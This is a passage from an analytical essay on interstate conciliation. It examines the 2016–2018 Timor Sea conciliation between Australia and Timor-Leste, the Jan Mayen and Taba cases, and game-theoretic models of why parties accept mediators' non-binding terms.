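The Timor Sea Conciliation Commission thinks these steps worked partly because they were not a strict exchange of concessions. Each government gave up something it had been keeping as leverage in case the conciliation failed. *When Crocodiles and Kangaroos Dance Together, Anything is Possible* (Bankes 2018) also treats them as a key early step. Timor-Leste took a real risk, since without CMATS its share of Greater Sunrise fell back on paper to about 18 per cent until the two governments agreed on something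 better. But the steps also fitted together well. One of the arbitrations concerned the validity of CMATS, so Timor-Leste had little use for that case once the treaty was gone. Australia gave up little by accepting the end of the treaty, because Timor-Leste had already said it intended to end it.

### From written statements to an issues paper

The conciliation then moved through a series of papers, some for both governments and some for only one.

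| Date | Paper | Who received it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2016 | Each government's statement on the boundary | The commission and the other government | Set out positions, with coordinates |
| 6 February 2017 | Issues papers | Each government received its own | Check that the commissioners had understood |
| 9 March 2017 | Joint issues paper | Both | Serve as a common reference |
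| 31 March 2017 | Non-paper with a sketch map | Both | Test reactions to a possible settlement |
| June and July 2017 | Guidance between sessions | Each government received its own | Say what still divided them |
| August 2017 | Terms that Timor-Leste's leaders could accept | Australia | Prepare a final offer |
| 30 August 2017 | Comprehensive package | Both | Reach agreement |

The commissioners limited the opening statements to thirty pages each. They knew that asking for legal argument could harden positions, but thought it worth the risk because a government that has to draw its line on a map also has to decide which of its aims matter most, and its ministries may not have agreed on that.

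Statements to a commission can also be used against a party years later. In 1947 Siam, now Thailand, gave a conciliation commission a map that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. When the International Court of Justice awarded the temple to Cambodia in 1962, it cited Siam's use of that map as part of the conduct that weighed against Thailand. The without-prejudice rule in the Timor Sea conciliation was meant to prevent statements from being used this way.

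In the February issues papers, the commissioners told each government what they understood its concerns to be. They asked what they had missed or misunderstood, and whether they could share the contents with the other side. Both governments agreed to a joint version. The commissioners write that the talks became productive only when both governments believed the commission was trying to understand them rather than push them off long-held positions. A summary that a government has itself corrected is fairly good evidence that the commission is trying to understand it.

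By March the commissioners expected that more legal argument would only entrench both sides, so they told the delegations which subjects they did not want to discuss further and treated the joint paper as a reference document.

### The non-paper of March 2017

A non-paper is a diplomatic document without official status. It lets its writers raise an idea with a government without formally proposing it, and the government can discuss the idea without formally responding.

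At the Washington session in the last week of March, the commissioners gave both delegations a non-paper containing a sketch map of a possible boundary. In the east, the line ran beyond the old joint area, as Timor-Leste wanted, but still cut through Greater Sunrise, which Timor-Leste opposed. The commissioners left open where that line would meet the boundary Australia had agreed with Indonesia in 1972. They also suggested that Australia and Timor-Leste manage Greater Sunrise together.

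The commissioners insisted that the compromise line was not a proposal and that other solutions were possible. They expected resistance, and both governments reacted strongly. The commissioners partly wanted this reaction, because a delegation that explains its objections to a particular line has begun to discuss outcomes. Neither government had to draw the line itself, so neither risked being accused of conceding it.

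A government that dislikes the draft may decide that the conciliators favour its opponent, and the first line drawn on a map can influence the bargaining even if it was a poor choice. The commissioners reduced the first risk by telling both governments that neither legal position seemed entirely correct. They thought the old joint area could not limit Timor-Leste's rights, but that the median line would need adjusting and a boundary through Greater Sunrise would not be unfair. They also saw no possible compromise that gave either country sole control of the fields.

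Some of the resistance came from the delegations' instructions. The commissioners asked the Australian delegation to consult its ministers if its mandate did not allow it to discuss the non-paper. In May the chairman flew to Canberra to see the foreign minister and the attorney-general, and on 1 June Australia reported that its delegation could now negotiate on the basis of the non-paper. Timor-Leste joined the next round of talks on an exploratory basis, without giving up its position on the boundary.

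### From the boundary to gas revenue

Each government's view of the eastern line depended on how the line would affect the Greater Sunrise fields. The commissioners therefore suggested discussing the fields separately, without prejudice to where the line would run.

Australia and Timor-Leste quickly agreed on some points. They had run the joint area together for years and had similar complaints about how it worked. Australia was content for Timor-Leste's petroleum regulator to supervise daily operations. The commissioners wrote a paper listing only the points they thought uncontroversial, and in July they set up a working group of officials from both sides to draft the rest.

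Revenue was harder, because the governments disagreed about how much each had gained from an earlier field, Bayu-Undan. By early 2017, production there had brought Timor-Leste about $23.5 billion in revenue and Australia about $2.4 billion. But a pipeline carried the gas to a plant in Darwin, Australia, that turned it into liquefied natural gas (LNG). Timor-Leste calculated that Australia had received 55 per cent of the total benefit once the plant's taxes and wider economic effects were included. Australia rejected the method, pointing out that the plant employed few people and that most of the profit had been taxed in Timor-Leste.

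The commissioners found neither analysis fully convincing. More importantly, they did not think that either could ever convince the other government. They explored ways of getting a neutral estimate, but both delegations eventually preferred to negotiate a simple difference in shares. Bankes quotes the treaty clause, which contains these terms:

| Where the pipeline goes | Timor-Leste's share | Australia's share |
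|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | 70 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Australia | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |

The country that gets the plant also gets the jobs and taxes it brings, so it receives a smaller share of the revenue from production. For every $1 billion of that revenue, Timor-Leste would receive $800 million if the plant were in Australia and $700 million if it were in Timor-Leste. The governments had in effect priced the plant at $100 million for every $1 billion of revenue, without having to agree on its actual value. They could also settle the shares before anyone had chosen a pipeline.

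### The package of 30 August 2017

By the end of July, four issues still divided Australia and Timor-Leste: the eastern line, the legal status of the seabed at Greater Sunrise, the revenue shares, and how far those shares should reflect wider economic benefits. Australia told the commissioners privately where it could be flexible. The chairman and another commissioner, Judge Koroma, then flew to Dili, Timor-Leste's capital.

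The commissioners met the chief negotiator, Xanana Gusmão, and separately saw the president, the prime minister, a former president and the leader of a major party. They also visited the south coast, where the government was building infrastructure for a petroleum industry. Timor-Leste's leaders said they could accept joint management of Greater Sunrise and a boundary through it, if their share of the revenue was large enough and the boundary could move later. The commissioners call these meetings a breakthrough. They passed the terms to Australia, which answered on 27 August with its own offer.

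The commissioners combined the two into a package in Copenhagen on 30 August, and both governments confirmed their acceptance by 1 September. They reached agreement in the sixth round of meetings since the ruling on competence, according to the dates in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Conciliation Commission issues Report and Recommendations* (2018).

Part of the southern boundary followed the median line, and part ran north of it. In the west, Timor-Leste received the Buffalo oil field, and Australia kept the Corallina and Laminaria fields until they ran out. In the east, the line ran mostly beyond Greater Sunrise before turning back through it. Timor-Leste also received all future revenue from the other fields in the old joint area, up from 90 per cent.

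Australia and Timor-Leste made the outer parts of the eastern and western lines of their seabed boundary provisional. Each will move automatically once the fields near it are exhausted and Timor-Leste has agreed its own seabed boundary with Indonesia. This let Timor-Leste accept the line through Greater Sunrise without accepting it permanently, and it avoided prejudging the talks with Indonesia. A court could hardly have ordered such an arrangement on its own initiative.

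The two delegations wrote most of the treaty text themselves and initialled it on 13 October. They then disagreed about when to sign. Australia wanted progress on the choice of pipeline first, because it thought earlier treaties had failed for lack of a plan to develop the fields. The initialled copy stayed with the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague for almost five months.

The governments signed the treaty in New York on 6 March 2018 without having chosen a pipeline. They confirmed only that day that they were willing to go ahead, and Bankes infers that there were doubts until the last moment. The rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed had helped the governments trade concessions, but if they had kept to it at the end, they would have lost the boundary agreement as well. Conciliators who build a package should probably know in advance which parts could take effect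 without the rest.

### The choice the commission could not settle

There were two plans for developing Greater Sunrise. The licence holders, led by Woodside, wanted to reuse the Darwin plant and much of the existing pipeline once Bayu-Undan ran out. Timor-Leste wanted a new pipeline across the Timor Trough and a new plant on its south coast. Australia said it had no preference but doubted that the Timorese plan would be profitable.

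Under the August package, the decision was due by 15 December 2017, or 1 February 2018 at the latest, because the Darwin plant might soon be committed to another gas field. During the autumn the governments and companies negotiated mostly without the commissioners. They exchanged a lot of data, but Timor-Leste and the companies each used the meetings to argue for the plan they already preferred.

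In December both governments asked the commissioners to intervene. The commissioners hired an oil and gas consultant and moved the deadline to 1 March. They also asked Timor-Leste and the companies what would make the other's plan attractive. This question is useful because the answers tend to be conditions that others can try to meet. On 23 February the commissioners delivered a comparison of the two plans and draft agreements for three outcomes, including no decision. Five days later Timor-Leste said it was not in a position to choose.

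One reason for the failure is that the companies could refuse to build but were not a party to the conciliation. They judged each plan by its return on investment, while Timor-Leste judged it by its effect on the national economy, so the consultant's figures could not show which plan was better. When Timor-Leste suggested adding an expert in development economics, the commissioners answered that they did not intend to recommend either plan. Their caution is understandable, since they might have lost Timor-Leste's trust just before the treaty was due to be signed if they had recommended Darwin, but it left the governments without a proposal, although they had more information.

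A pipeline is also hard to split, and the governments had already used the obvious compensation, a larger share of revenue for the country without the plant. The deadline put little pressure on Timor-Leste because missing it mainly threatened the plan Timor-Leste did not want. Schofield and Strating regard the unresolved choice as materially the most important part of the dispute, which fairly qualifies the success of the boundary talks.

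Timor-Leste has since got closer to its aim by buying out the companies. ConocoPhillips and Shell sold their stakes in 2018 for a total of $650 million (Clark and Tan, *Woodside Exit Sends East Timor Searching for Greater Sunrise Partner*). Woodside, which had long opposed the Timorese plan, agreed in November 2025 to study a plant in Timor-Leste producing about five million tonnes of LNG a year (Offshore Engineer, *Greater Sunrise Moves to Next Phase with Timor-Leste, Woodside Deal*). By September 2026 the two governments and the companies had finished technical talks on a petroleum mining code, a production-sharing contract and a tax regime (RTP, *Petrolífera australiana Woodside acorda vender participação no Greater Sunrise à Timor GAP*).

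On 27 October 2026 Woodside agreed to sell its 33.44 per cent stake in Greater Sunrise to Timor-Leste's national company, Timor GAP, for up to $200 million. Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Agrees to Sell Greater Sunrise Stake to TIMOR GAP* (2026) reports that $175 million of this is due only after the first cargo of gas. Woodside expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. Timor GAP would own the whole project once it also acquired the 10 per cent stake that Osaka Gas agreed to sell in September. It plans a pipeline to Natarbora on the south coast, but that plan has not yet been formally selected.

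Timor-Leste still needs an experienced operator and a great deal of money. Clark's *Le Timor oriental prend le contrôle du projet gazier Greater Sunrise* cites a leaked 2022 study that put the cost at $14.1 billion, while the country's petroleum fund held $18.9 billion in June 2026. The target for first gas has slipped to 2034, sixteen years after the treaty. If Timor-Leste builds the plant, it will receive 70 per cent of the revenue under the 2017 clause. The conditional shares have therefore remained useful, although the choice they were designed for took far longer than planned.

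### Jan Mayen, 1980 to 1981

The conciliation between Iceland and Norway was quicker and simpler. Jan Mayen is a small Norwegian island with no permanent population, and the 200-mile zones of Iceland and Norway overlapped between it and Iceland. In their agreement of May 1980, Norway accepted that Iceland's fishing zone would extend the full 200 miles. The two countries asked a commission to recommend what to do about the seabed, taking into account Iceland's strong economic interests in the area.

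Elliot Richardson, who had led the US delegation at the law of the sea conference, chaired the three-member commission. The other members, Hans Andersen of Iceland and Jens Evensen of Norway, were among their governments' most senior law of the sea negotiators. Conciliators so close to the parties would fail Kohen's test of impartiality, but they knew their governments' limits, and Richardson could help them use that knowledge to draft a joint text.

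The commission asked geologists whether the undersea ridge south of Jan Mayen belonged naturally to Iceland or Norway. They reported that it was geologically distinct from both, so neither government could build a strong claim on it. The commission then recommended that the seabed boundary follow the 200-mile line already agreed for fishing, which gave Iceland more than a median line would have.

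In return, the commission proposed a joint development zone of about 45,000 square kilometres over the part of the ridge most likely to hold oil. Nearly three-quarters of the zone lay on Norway's side of the boundary. Each country would have the right to a 25 per cent share in petroleum activity on the other's side, and Norway would pay most of the cost of early exploration. The treaty of October 1981 adopted almost all of these terms.

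The members of the Jan Mayen conciliation commission described their task as finding "acceptable and equitable solutions", in a passage of their report quoted by the Timor Sea Conciliation Commission. Their task was easier than their successors' because the two governments had already settled the fishing question, which mattered most to Iceland. Nobody had found any oil either, and an unproven area is easier to divide than a field with a known value and companies waiting to develop it. Iceland issued licences in the area from 2013, and Norway took up its 25 per cent share, but the companies later gave up the licences without producing anything.

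### The failed attempt at Taba

The conciliation attempt that Egypt and Israel built into their Taba arbitration had almost none of these advantages. The two governments disagreed about where the old boundary pillars had stood, and the main area at stake was a short strip of beach on the Gulf of Aqaba with an Israeli-built hotel. Under the 1986 agreement, the full tribunal could only choose between the pillar positions the two governments put forward. The three members who attempted conciliation had more freedom, but they could send the governments a recommendation only if all three approved it, so the Egyptian or the Israeli member could block it.

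Their attempt produced no terms that both governments would accept, and in September 1988 the tribunal ruled for Egypt on the pillar that decided who owned the hotel. The talks were confidential, so explanations of the failure rest partly on inference. Apart from the veto, both governments had committed themselves to legal arguments in written pleadings and were awaiting a binding ruling. A government that expects to win everything in a few months has little reason to accept part of it now. Egypt also regarded the land as the last piece of Sinai that Israel owed it under their 1979 peace treaty, so it could hardly bargain over sovereignty.

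In February 1989 Egypt and Israel agreed that Egypt would buy the hotel and that Israelis could visit the area without visas. A conciliator might have offered similar terms two years earlier, but they seem to have become acceptable only after the tribunal ruled on who owned the beach. This suggests that some disputes need a ruling on one point before a single proposal can resolve the practical questions.

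### Choices in drafting

Conciliators have to decide whether to give reasons for their terms. Reasons can persuade officials and help a government answer critics who ask why it settled. But they also give the government more to object to, and may weaken its case in other disputes. Australia, for example, had to consider its boundary with Indonesia when it settled one with Timor-Leste. In the preamble of their 2018 treaty, Australia and Timor-Leste therefore said only that the agreement rests on "a mutual accommodation" and leaves both governments' legal positions intact. The commissioners had given their views on the law in private, and it seems sensible to keep such views out of the published terms.

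Conciliators seldom rely on legal or practical grounds alone. The Timor Sea commissioners used the law mainly to rule out extreme outcomes, then looked for workable terms within those limits. The Jan Mayen commission relied on geology and economic need. At Taba, the governments had framed the dispute as a question of historical fact with a yes-or-no answer, which left very little room for practical terms. Parties with a strong interest in a legal precedent may see practical terms as an evasion, and a court would probably serve them better.

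A single draft keeps everyone working on the same text. Offering several seems to leave the parties freer, but each party can then defend the one it prefers. The Timor Sea commissioners offered one set of ideas for the boundary, and the parties reached an agreement five months later, but the three draft agreements they prepared for the pipeline led to no decision. The pipeline was harder to settle for other reasons, so this comparison proves little by itself. Still, a commission that offers alternatives should have some idea of how the parties will choose between them.

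Conciliators must also decide when to publish. The non-paper of March 2017 became public only with the final report in 2018. If newspapers had printed the sketch map at the time, both governments would have had to denounce it and might then have struggled to return to the subject in June. A published recommendation can also become a minimum demand for the side it favours, as the first board's terms did for the unions at the Long Island Rail Road.

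Publication is more useful when negotiators already want to accept the proposal and need to convince people at home. It can also pressure a party that refuses reasonable terms, although that party may respond by attacking the commission. For most disputes, it makes sense to keep the drafts private until both governments have agreed or the talks have clearly failed, and to decide at the start what will be published in either case.

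## Why parties accept terms that nobody can enforce

Nobody could have forced Timor-Leste or Australia to accept the package of 30 August 2017. Each accepted because it preferred the terms to what it expected without them. Economists and political scientists use simple bargaining models to work out when both sides will prefer a settlement and how a third party with no power of its own might help them reach one. Most of these models are about war, but the conflict could equally be a strike or a lawsuit. Their "mediator" is anyone who can recommend terms but not impose them, so the results also apply to conciliation commissions.

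### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, such as an area of seabed, and the winner of a conflict would take all of it. A would win with probability p. Whoever wins, the conflict would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b. A therefore expects p − a from conflict, and B expects 1 − p − b.

If they settle instead, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers this to conflict if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to conflict if x is between p − a and p + b. The width of this bargaining range, a + b, is the total cost that the two sides save by not fighting. If A would win with probability 0.8 and each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The range depends on how likely each side is to win, and a settlement inside it need not be fair.

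As long as conflict causes losses, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they do. Governments have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they sometimes cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

### Why B takes a gamble

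Private information can cause a conflict that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and only A knows which it is. Each side's cost is still 0.1, so a strong A will accept 0.7 or more and a weak A 0.3 or more. B makes one offer, believing there is a 40 per cent chance that A is strong.

| What B does | If A is strong | If A is weak | B expects | Chance of conflict |
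|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers A 0.7 | A accepts, B gets 0.3 | A accepts, B gets 0.3 | 0.30 | None |
| Offers A 0.3 | A fights, B expects 0.1 | A accepts, B gets 0.7 | 0.46 | 40 per cent |
| Learns A's strength from a commission and matches its offer | A accepts 0.7, B gets 0.3 | A accepts 0.3, B gets 0.7 | 0.54 | None |

Without a commission, B makes the low offer, although it knows this will lead to conflict two times in five. If a commission credibly reveals A's strength, they avoid conflict and B gains 0.08 on average. A gains nothing, because it gets 0.7 when strong and 0.3 when weak, with or without the commission. B cannot rely on A to report its own strength, because a weak A would gain a great deal if B thought it was strong.

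The commission can reduce the risk of conflict even if it sometimes makes mistakes. If it judges A's strength correctly four times out of five and B follows its advice, the chance of conflict falls to 8 per cent. But B has reason to follow the advice only if the commission is right at least three times in four. Below that, B does better to make the low offer whatever the commission reports.

The example depends on several simplifying assumptions. The two sides can divide the stake in any proportion, which was not true of the hotel at Taba or the pipeline from Greater Sunrise. A can only accept B's offer or fight. Neither side minds taking risks, both keep any agreement they make, and B knows both sides' costs and the two strengths A might have. Most importantly, the commission somehow finds out how strong A is, and B believes the commission. Much of the research on mediation concerns whether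 a third party can get such information and be believed.

### Why B might not believe a neutral mediator

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a party should not trust a mediator who mainly wants peace, even one who favours neither side.

The commission that is right four times out of five shows why. When it thinks A is weak, there is a one-in-seven chance that A is strong. If it tells B that A is weak, B makes the low offer, and there is a one-in-seven risk of conflict. If it says that A is strong, B makes the high offer and there is no risk. A commission that cares only about preventing conflict will therefore always say that A is strong. B can work this out, so it ignores the commission and goes back to the low offer.

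In Kydd's model, B believes a mediator who partly shares B's interests. Such a mediator does not want B to give away 0.7 when 0.3 would be enough, and would say so if A seemed weak. B can therefore believe the same mediator when it advises a concession. (A mediator can be too biased, but only if it is more reluctant to make concessions than B is.)

Kydd compares two cases of mediation. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign, and according to a Russian source the Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to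 take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. The comparison suggests that a warning is more credible from a mediator who sympathises with the side being warned. But Milosevic had also been under bombardment for weeks, and Kydd cites a rival account in which Russia no longer took his side and the threat of invasion mattered little.

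Kydd's argument applies only to warnings about how determined the other side is, which are one of many things mediators provide. But it suggests a use for the conciliators that each government appoints. A government may dismiss a neutral chairman's warning that its opponent will not give way, but find the same warning harder to dismiss when it comes from the member it chose itself.

### When carrying messages adds nothing

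Kydd assumes the mediator has some information of its own. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) consider a mediator that knows only what it learns from the two parties. Their mediator can have any bias and hold any number of meetings, private or joint. They also assume the parties are unsure of each other's costs or resolve (how much each is willing to bear), rather than of who would win.

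They prove that, under these conditions, a mediator can achieve nothing that the parties could not achieve by talking directly. If a government expects the mediator to pass on what it says, it will tell the mediator the same lies it would tell its opponent. If it expects the mediator to pass on nothing, it can safely tell the truth, but its opponent learns nothing. The proof shows how direct talks could replace any mediator. Each side announces its costs and a random number, and the two numbers together select one of the outcomes the mediator might have recommended. Neither side can influence the selection through its choice of number.

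Alastair Smith and Allan Stam had also raised doubts about mediators in 2003, using a model in which the two sides disagree about who is likely to win. The mediator in their model has independent information, but a mediator who wants the fighting to stop has a reason to say whatever will stop it.

A laboratory experiment partly supports Fey and Ramsay's result. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues had 212 students at the University of Maryland play Ecuador and Peru in a border crisis. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, and some had one who could also offer rewards and threaten punishments. Only mediators with these extra powers improved the players' results or shortened the crisis. But pairs with either kind of mediator reached agreement more often than pairs without one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a messenger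 adds nothing.

The theorem still allows a mediator to help by investigating. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, an American official who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. He shared American intelligence and the results of war games, and told both governments that neither would gain from a war. Fey and Ramsay also note that a third party can find out how much oil lies under a disputed territory. This favors conciliation over simpler kinds of mediation, because conciliators often have the power to establish facts. If the two sides would otherwise go to court, for instance, reliable findings can bring their estimates of their chances closer together. An inquiry is much less able to discover what a government would endure before giving way.

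### How a mediator can match an arbitrator

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) is more optimistic. In its model, a mediator prevents conflict as often as an arbitrator who can enforce awards. As in Fey and Ramsay's model, the mediator knows only what the parties say and has no force or money. But here the parties are unsure of each other's strength, and therefore of who would win.

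In a simple case, two governments dispute a stake worth 1. Each has a 40 per cent chance of being strong and knows only its own strength. War would destroy a fifth of the stake. A strong government beats a weak one three times out of four, and equally matched governments each win half the time. A strong government expects 0.6 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting another strong one. Its average is 0.52, so it will refuse an equal split if it learns nothing about its opponent.

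The mediator asks each government in private how strong it is, and then follows a plan that both know in advance:

| What the governments report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends equal shares |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.6 for the strong side three times out of four, and equal shares otherwise |
| Both strong | Recommends equal shares in 37.5 per cent of cases, and otherwise gives up, after which they fight |

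When a strong government receives a recommendation of equal shares, it considers its opponent equally likely to be strong or weak. It therefore expects 0.5 from fighting, the same share the mediator recommended, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak government could claim to be strong to get better terms, but the talks would probably collapse if its opponent made the same claim. It expects 0.47 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying.

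An arbitrator would always award the strong side 0.575 against a weak one. The strong side would learn from this award that its opponent was weak and would prefer to fight, expecting to get 0.6, but the arbitrator can prevent this. A mediator cannot, so it sometimes recommends 0.6 and sometimes 0.5, which also averages 0.575. War breaks out in 10 per cent of disputes under either procedure, compared with at least about 13 per cent when the governments talk directly at a single meeting and 16 per cent when they only state their demands without talking first.

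This explains the disagreement with Fey and Ramsay. If a government knows who would win and is unsure only how much its opponent is willing to bear, it knows what it would get from fighting, so the mediator gains nothing by withholding information. But a government that is unsure of its opponent's strength has to decide based on its beliefs about that strength, which the mediator can influence by revealing less than it knows.

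The result depends on several conditions:

- The mediator meets each side alone and keeps what it hears confidential.
- It favours neither side and has no private information of its own.
- It can commit itself to ending the talks in some cases, even when it knows enough to recommend terms that both sides would accept.

The Timor Sea conciliation met the first condition unusually well through its separate meetings and disclosure rules. Annex V makes that condition harder to meet by requiring a report if talks fail, because a government may expect its admissions to influence the report.

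A bigger problem is that the model needs a mediator who will walk away because of what the parties have claimed. Kydd objected to earlier models of this kind because a mediator who wants to prevent conflict will not deliberately let one happen. Hörner and colleagues accept that without a commitment to walk away, mediation may do no better than direct talks. For *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019), Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues interviewed Gianluca Esposito, who had taken part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators know how important it is to threaten credibly to quit. That is one practitioner's opinion, and a mediator who knows the threat is useful may still not carry it out. A commission whose mandate expires on a fixed date may find it easier to stop than a foreign minister would, but it would be stopping because of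 the date and not because of the parties' claims.

A mediator may also improve on direct talks in only a narrow range of cases. With the numbers above, a mediator does better only if the chance that a government is strong is between a third and a half. Below a third, direct talks work equally well, and from a half upwards, even strong governments accept equal shares. A mediator would have an advantage in more cases if war destroyed more of the stake.

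A conciliator can propose terms that do not let one government work out what the other has confided. This is the practical equivalent of drawing lots to choose a recommendation, which no real conciliator does. Protecting confidences this way is harder if the commission gives full reasons for its terms.

All these models assume that each side knows what a settlement is worth to it. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, drop this assumption. In their model, the mediator goes back and forth between the parties, and each gradually learns in private how much it would gain from a deal. They find that repeated meetings always lead to an efficient settlement, while mediation without this back-and-forth cannot guarantee one. Their model seems closer to the Timor Sea talks, where each government had to work out its own priorities.

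### Focal points, political cover and reputation

Governments that know each other's strength can still fail to agree, because too many settlements would be acceptable. If any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 of the stake is better for both sides than conflict, A may hold out for 0.88 while B refuses to give more than 0.72. Meirowitz and colleagues model this by having both sides state their demands simultaneously and fight if the demands add up to more than the stake.

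The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. A commission's proposal can become one even if it contains no new information. A can give up hoping for 0.88 once it expects B to settle only at the commission's figure. The Long Island Rail Road and its unions seem to have done something like this when they ended a strike by agreeing to the raise the first board had recommended. But the board may simply have guessed correctly what they would accept, and the terms alone cannot show which explanation is right. Focal points lose force if there are several. A second commission, or a rival proposal from a powerful ally, gives each side a different figure to defend.

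Conciliation can also give leaders political cover. A minister who would accept a settlement in private may fear that voters will see it as a surrender, since they cannot easily tell a necessary concession from an unnecessary one. If an impartial commission recommends the concession, voters have some reason to think that a tougher minister would not have done better. The commissioners can also make the settlement easier to accept by wording their report to protect a government's honour, as the Dogger Bank admirals did. A recommendation provides the most cover when the commission might plausibly have recommended something else, because voters learn nothing about the merits of a case from commissioners who always split the difference.

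Sometimes a government needs political cover just to talk. Fey and Ramsay mention the Oslo accords, where Israel's government faced strong opposition at home to direct negotiations with the Palestinians, and Norway provided cover for secret talks. They accept that mediators can be useful in this way even when they have no information of their own. But cover can fail, as it did in 2022, when American rail union leaders could point to a presidential board's recommendations and members of four unions still voted the deal down.

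Concern for its reputation can also lead a government to accept terms it dislikes. If it expects further disputes with the same neighbour, it may worry that refusing a reasonable proposal now could make the neighbour less willing to compromise later. Iceland and Norway, which share fishing grounds, had more reason to worry about this than two countries that rarely deal with each other. Concern for reputation can also discourage a settlement, because conceding to one neighbour may encourage claims from another. Terms that leave each side's legal position intact reduce this worry.

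Finally, rejecting a reasoned report can hurt the party that refuses. Other governments may withhold aid or votes from it, and its domestic opponents can quote the report. In the bargaining model, this lowers the payoff from conflict for whoever rejects the terms. If refusal would lower a strong A's payoff by a further 0.1, A would accept 0.6 instead of holding out for 0.7. However, a government that foresees this loss may refuse conciliation at the start. The loss also has to be large compared with the stake, and Japan evidently cared less about its standing in the League than about keeping Manchuria.

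### Promises that will not last

Even if both sides know everything about each other, they may fight because neither can guarantee how it will behave later. This is the commitment problem, which is most severe when one side is about to become much stronger.

Suppose A and B divide an income of 1 each year for five years. Both know that A would win a war with probability 0.4 this year and 0.8 from next year. The winner of a war gets all the income from then on, but fighting costs each side a tenth of that income. If B fights now, it expects half of the five years' income, or 2.5. If it waits, it can receive at most 1 this year. From next year A can expect 0.7 of the income from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves B at most 0.3 in each of the remaining four years. Waiting therefore gives B at most 2.2, so it attacks now.

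Both sides would be better off if A took 0.4 every year. Over the five years, A would receive 2 and B would receive 3, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 from a war now. A would willingly promise this today, but B knows that next year A could break the promise and expect 0.7 of the remaining income. A commission could describe this problem accurately without changing A's incentive to break the promise.

Conciliators can sometimes write terms that make breaking the agreement less tempting. They can slow a shift in power by limiting forces near a border, or have the stronger side give up something now that it cannot easily take back. They can also divide a settlement into stages, so that a side that breaks its word loses the next benefit. Parts of the Timor Sea boundary move automatically, which helps in a milder way because neither government has to rely on the other's willingness to renegotiate. Such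 terms don't help much if one side will soon be able to take everything and no outsider will stop it. An outside guarantee may then help more than a better proposal, but a commission can only suggest that guarantee.

### How a procedure can encourage arming

Most models start with an existing dispute. Meirowitz and colleagues instead ask whether governments will arm differently if they expect help in settling their disputes. In their model, each side secretly decides whether to pay to arm. The risk of war with an opponent that has also armed discourages arming, so a procedure that makes such wars less likely also makes arming more attractive.

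The table applies their model to the numbers used for Hörner and colleagues' mediator, with an arming cost of 0.06. It assumes, for illustration, that direct talks let one in nine pairs of strong governments settle.

| Procedure | Chance of war if 40 per cent arm | Share that arm when they expect the procedure | Resulting chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 16 per cent | 40 per cent | 16 per cent |
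| Direct talks | 14 per cent | 45 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Confidential mediator | 10 per cent | 36 per cent | 11 per cent |

Direct talks make war less likely in any given dispute, but they also lead more governments to arm, which raises the total risk of war. A confidential mediator reduces both risks. The mediator's recommendations leave strong governments no better off than if they fought and improve the terms for weak ones, so arming brings a smaller advantage. This happens even if the mediator isn't trying to discourage arming, because the terms that keep a weak government from claiming to be strong also make it less worthwhile to become strong.

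Meirowitz and colleagues prove their comparison for moderate arming costs and assume that arming is secret. They leave open what would happen if inspectors or spies could observe it. Their favourable result also requires a mediator who will sometimes quit, though it still holds if there is a small chance that the mediator won't. The result therefore does not imply that every conciliation treaty will reduce arming. A commission that hears the parties separately and keeps their confidences is fairly close to the mediator in the model. One that makes each side reveal its strength to the other is closer to direct talks, and governments that expect such a procedure may have more reason to arm beforehand.

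## Success rates and unequal power

Whether conciliation works depends on which of four outcomes counts as success: the dispute does not escalate during the procedure, the parties accept the commission's proposal, they comply with what they accepted (for example, by paying money or withdrawing troops), or the dispute ends and neither government raises the claim again.

A procedure may achieve only some of these. Bolivia and Paraguay accepted terms for their border clashes in 1929 and carried them out, then went to war over the land itself. Argentina and Chile obtained a binding award in 1977 on three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. Argentina rejected it and moved troops to the border. The Vatican then mediated for about four years, according to *Examining conflict management technique sequences in international claims* (Bakaki and Mehrl, 2021). The treaty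 that followed left the islands to Chile, gave Argentina maritime rights and ended the claim.

### The known conciliations

The best available total is the NUS Centre for International Law's figure of around 20 conciliations, which does not show how many succeeded. The figure includes only one case under a multilateral treaty, the Timor Sea conciliation, so it leaves out the later complaints under the racial discrimination convention.

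Secrecy probably makes conciliation look more successful than it is. A successful conciliation usually ends in a treaty, which governments publish, while a failed one may leave no public record. But this is uncertain, because some small disputes may also have been settled quietly.

The table shows what happened in eight of the better documented cases.

| Case | Escalation | Terms accepted? | Complied with? | Dispute over? |
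|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia and Paraguay, 1929 | None during the procedure, war in 1932 | Yes, for the 1928 clashes | Yes, by July 1930 | No |
| Iceland and Norway, 1980–81 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt and Israel (Taba), 1986–88 | None | No | – | Yes, after arbitration |
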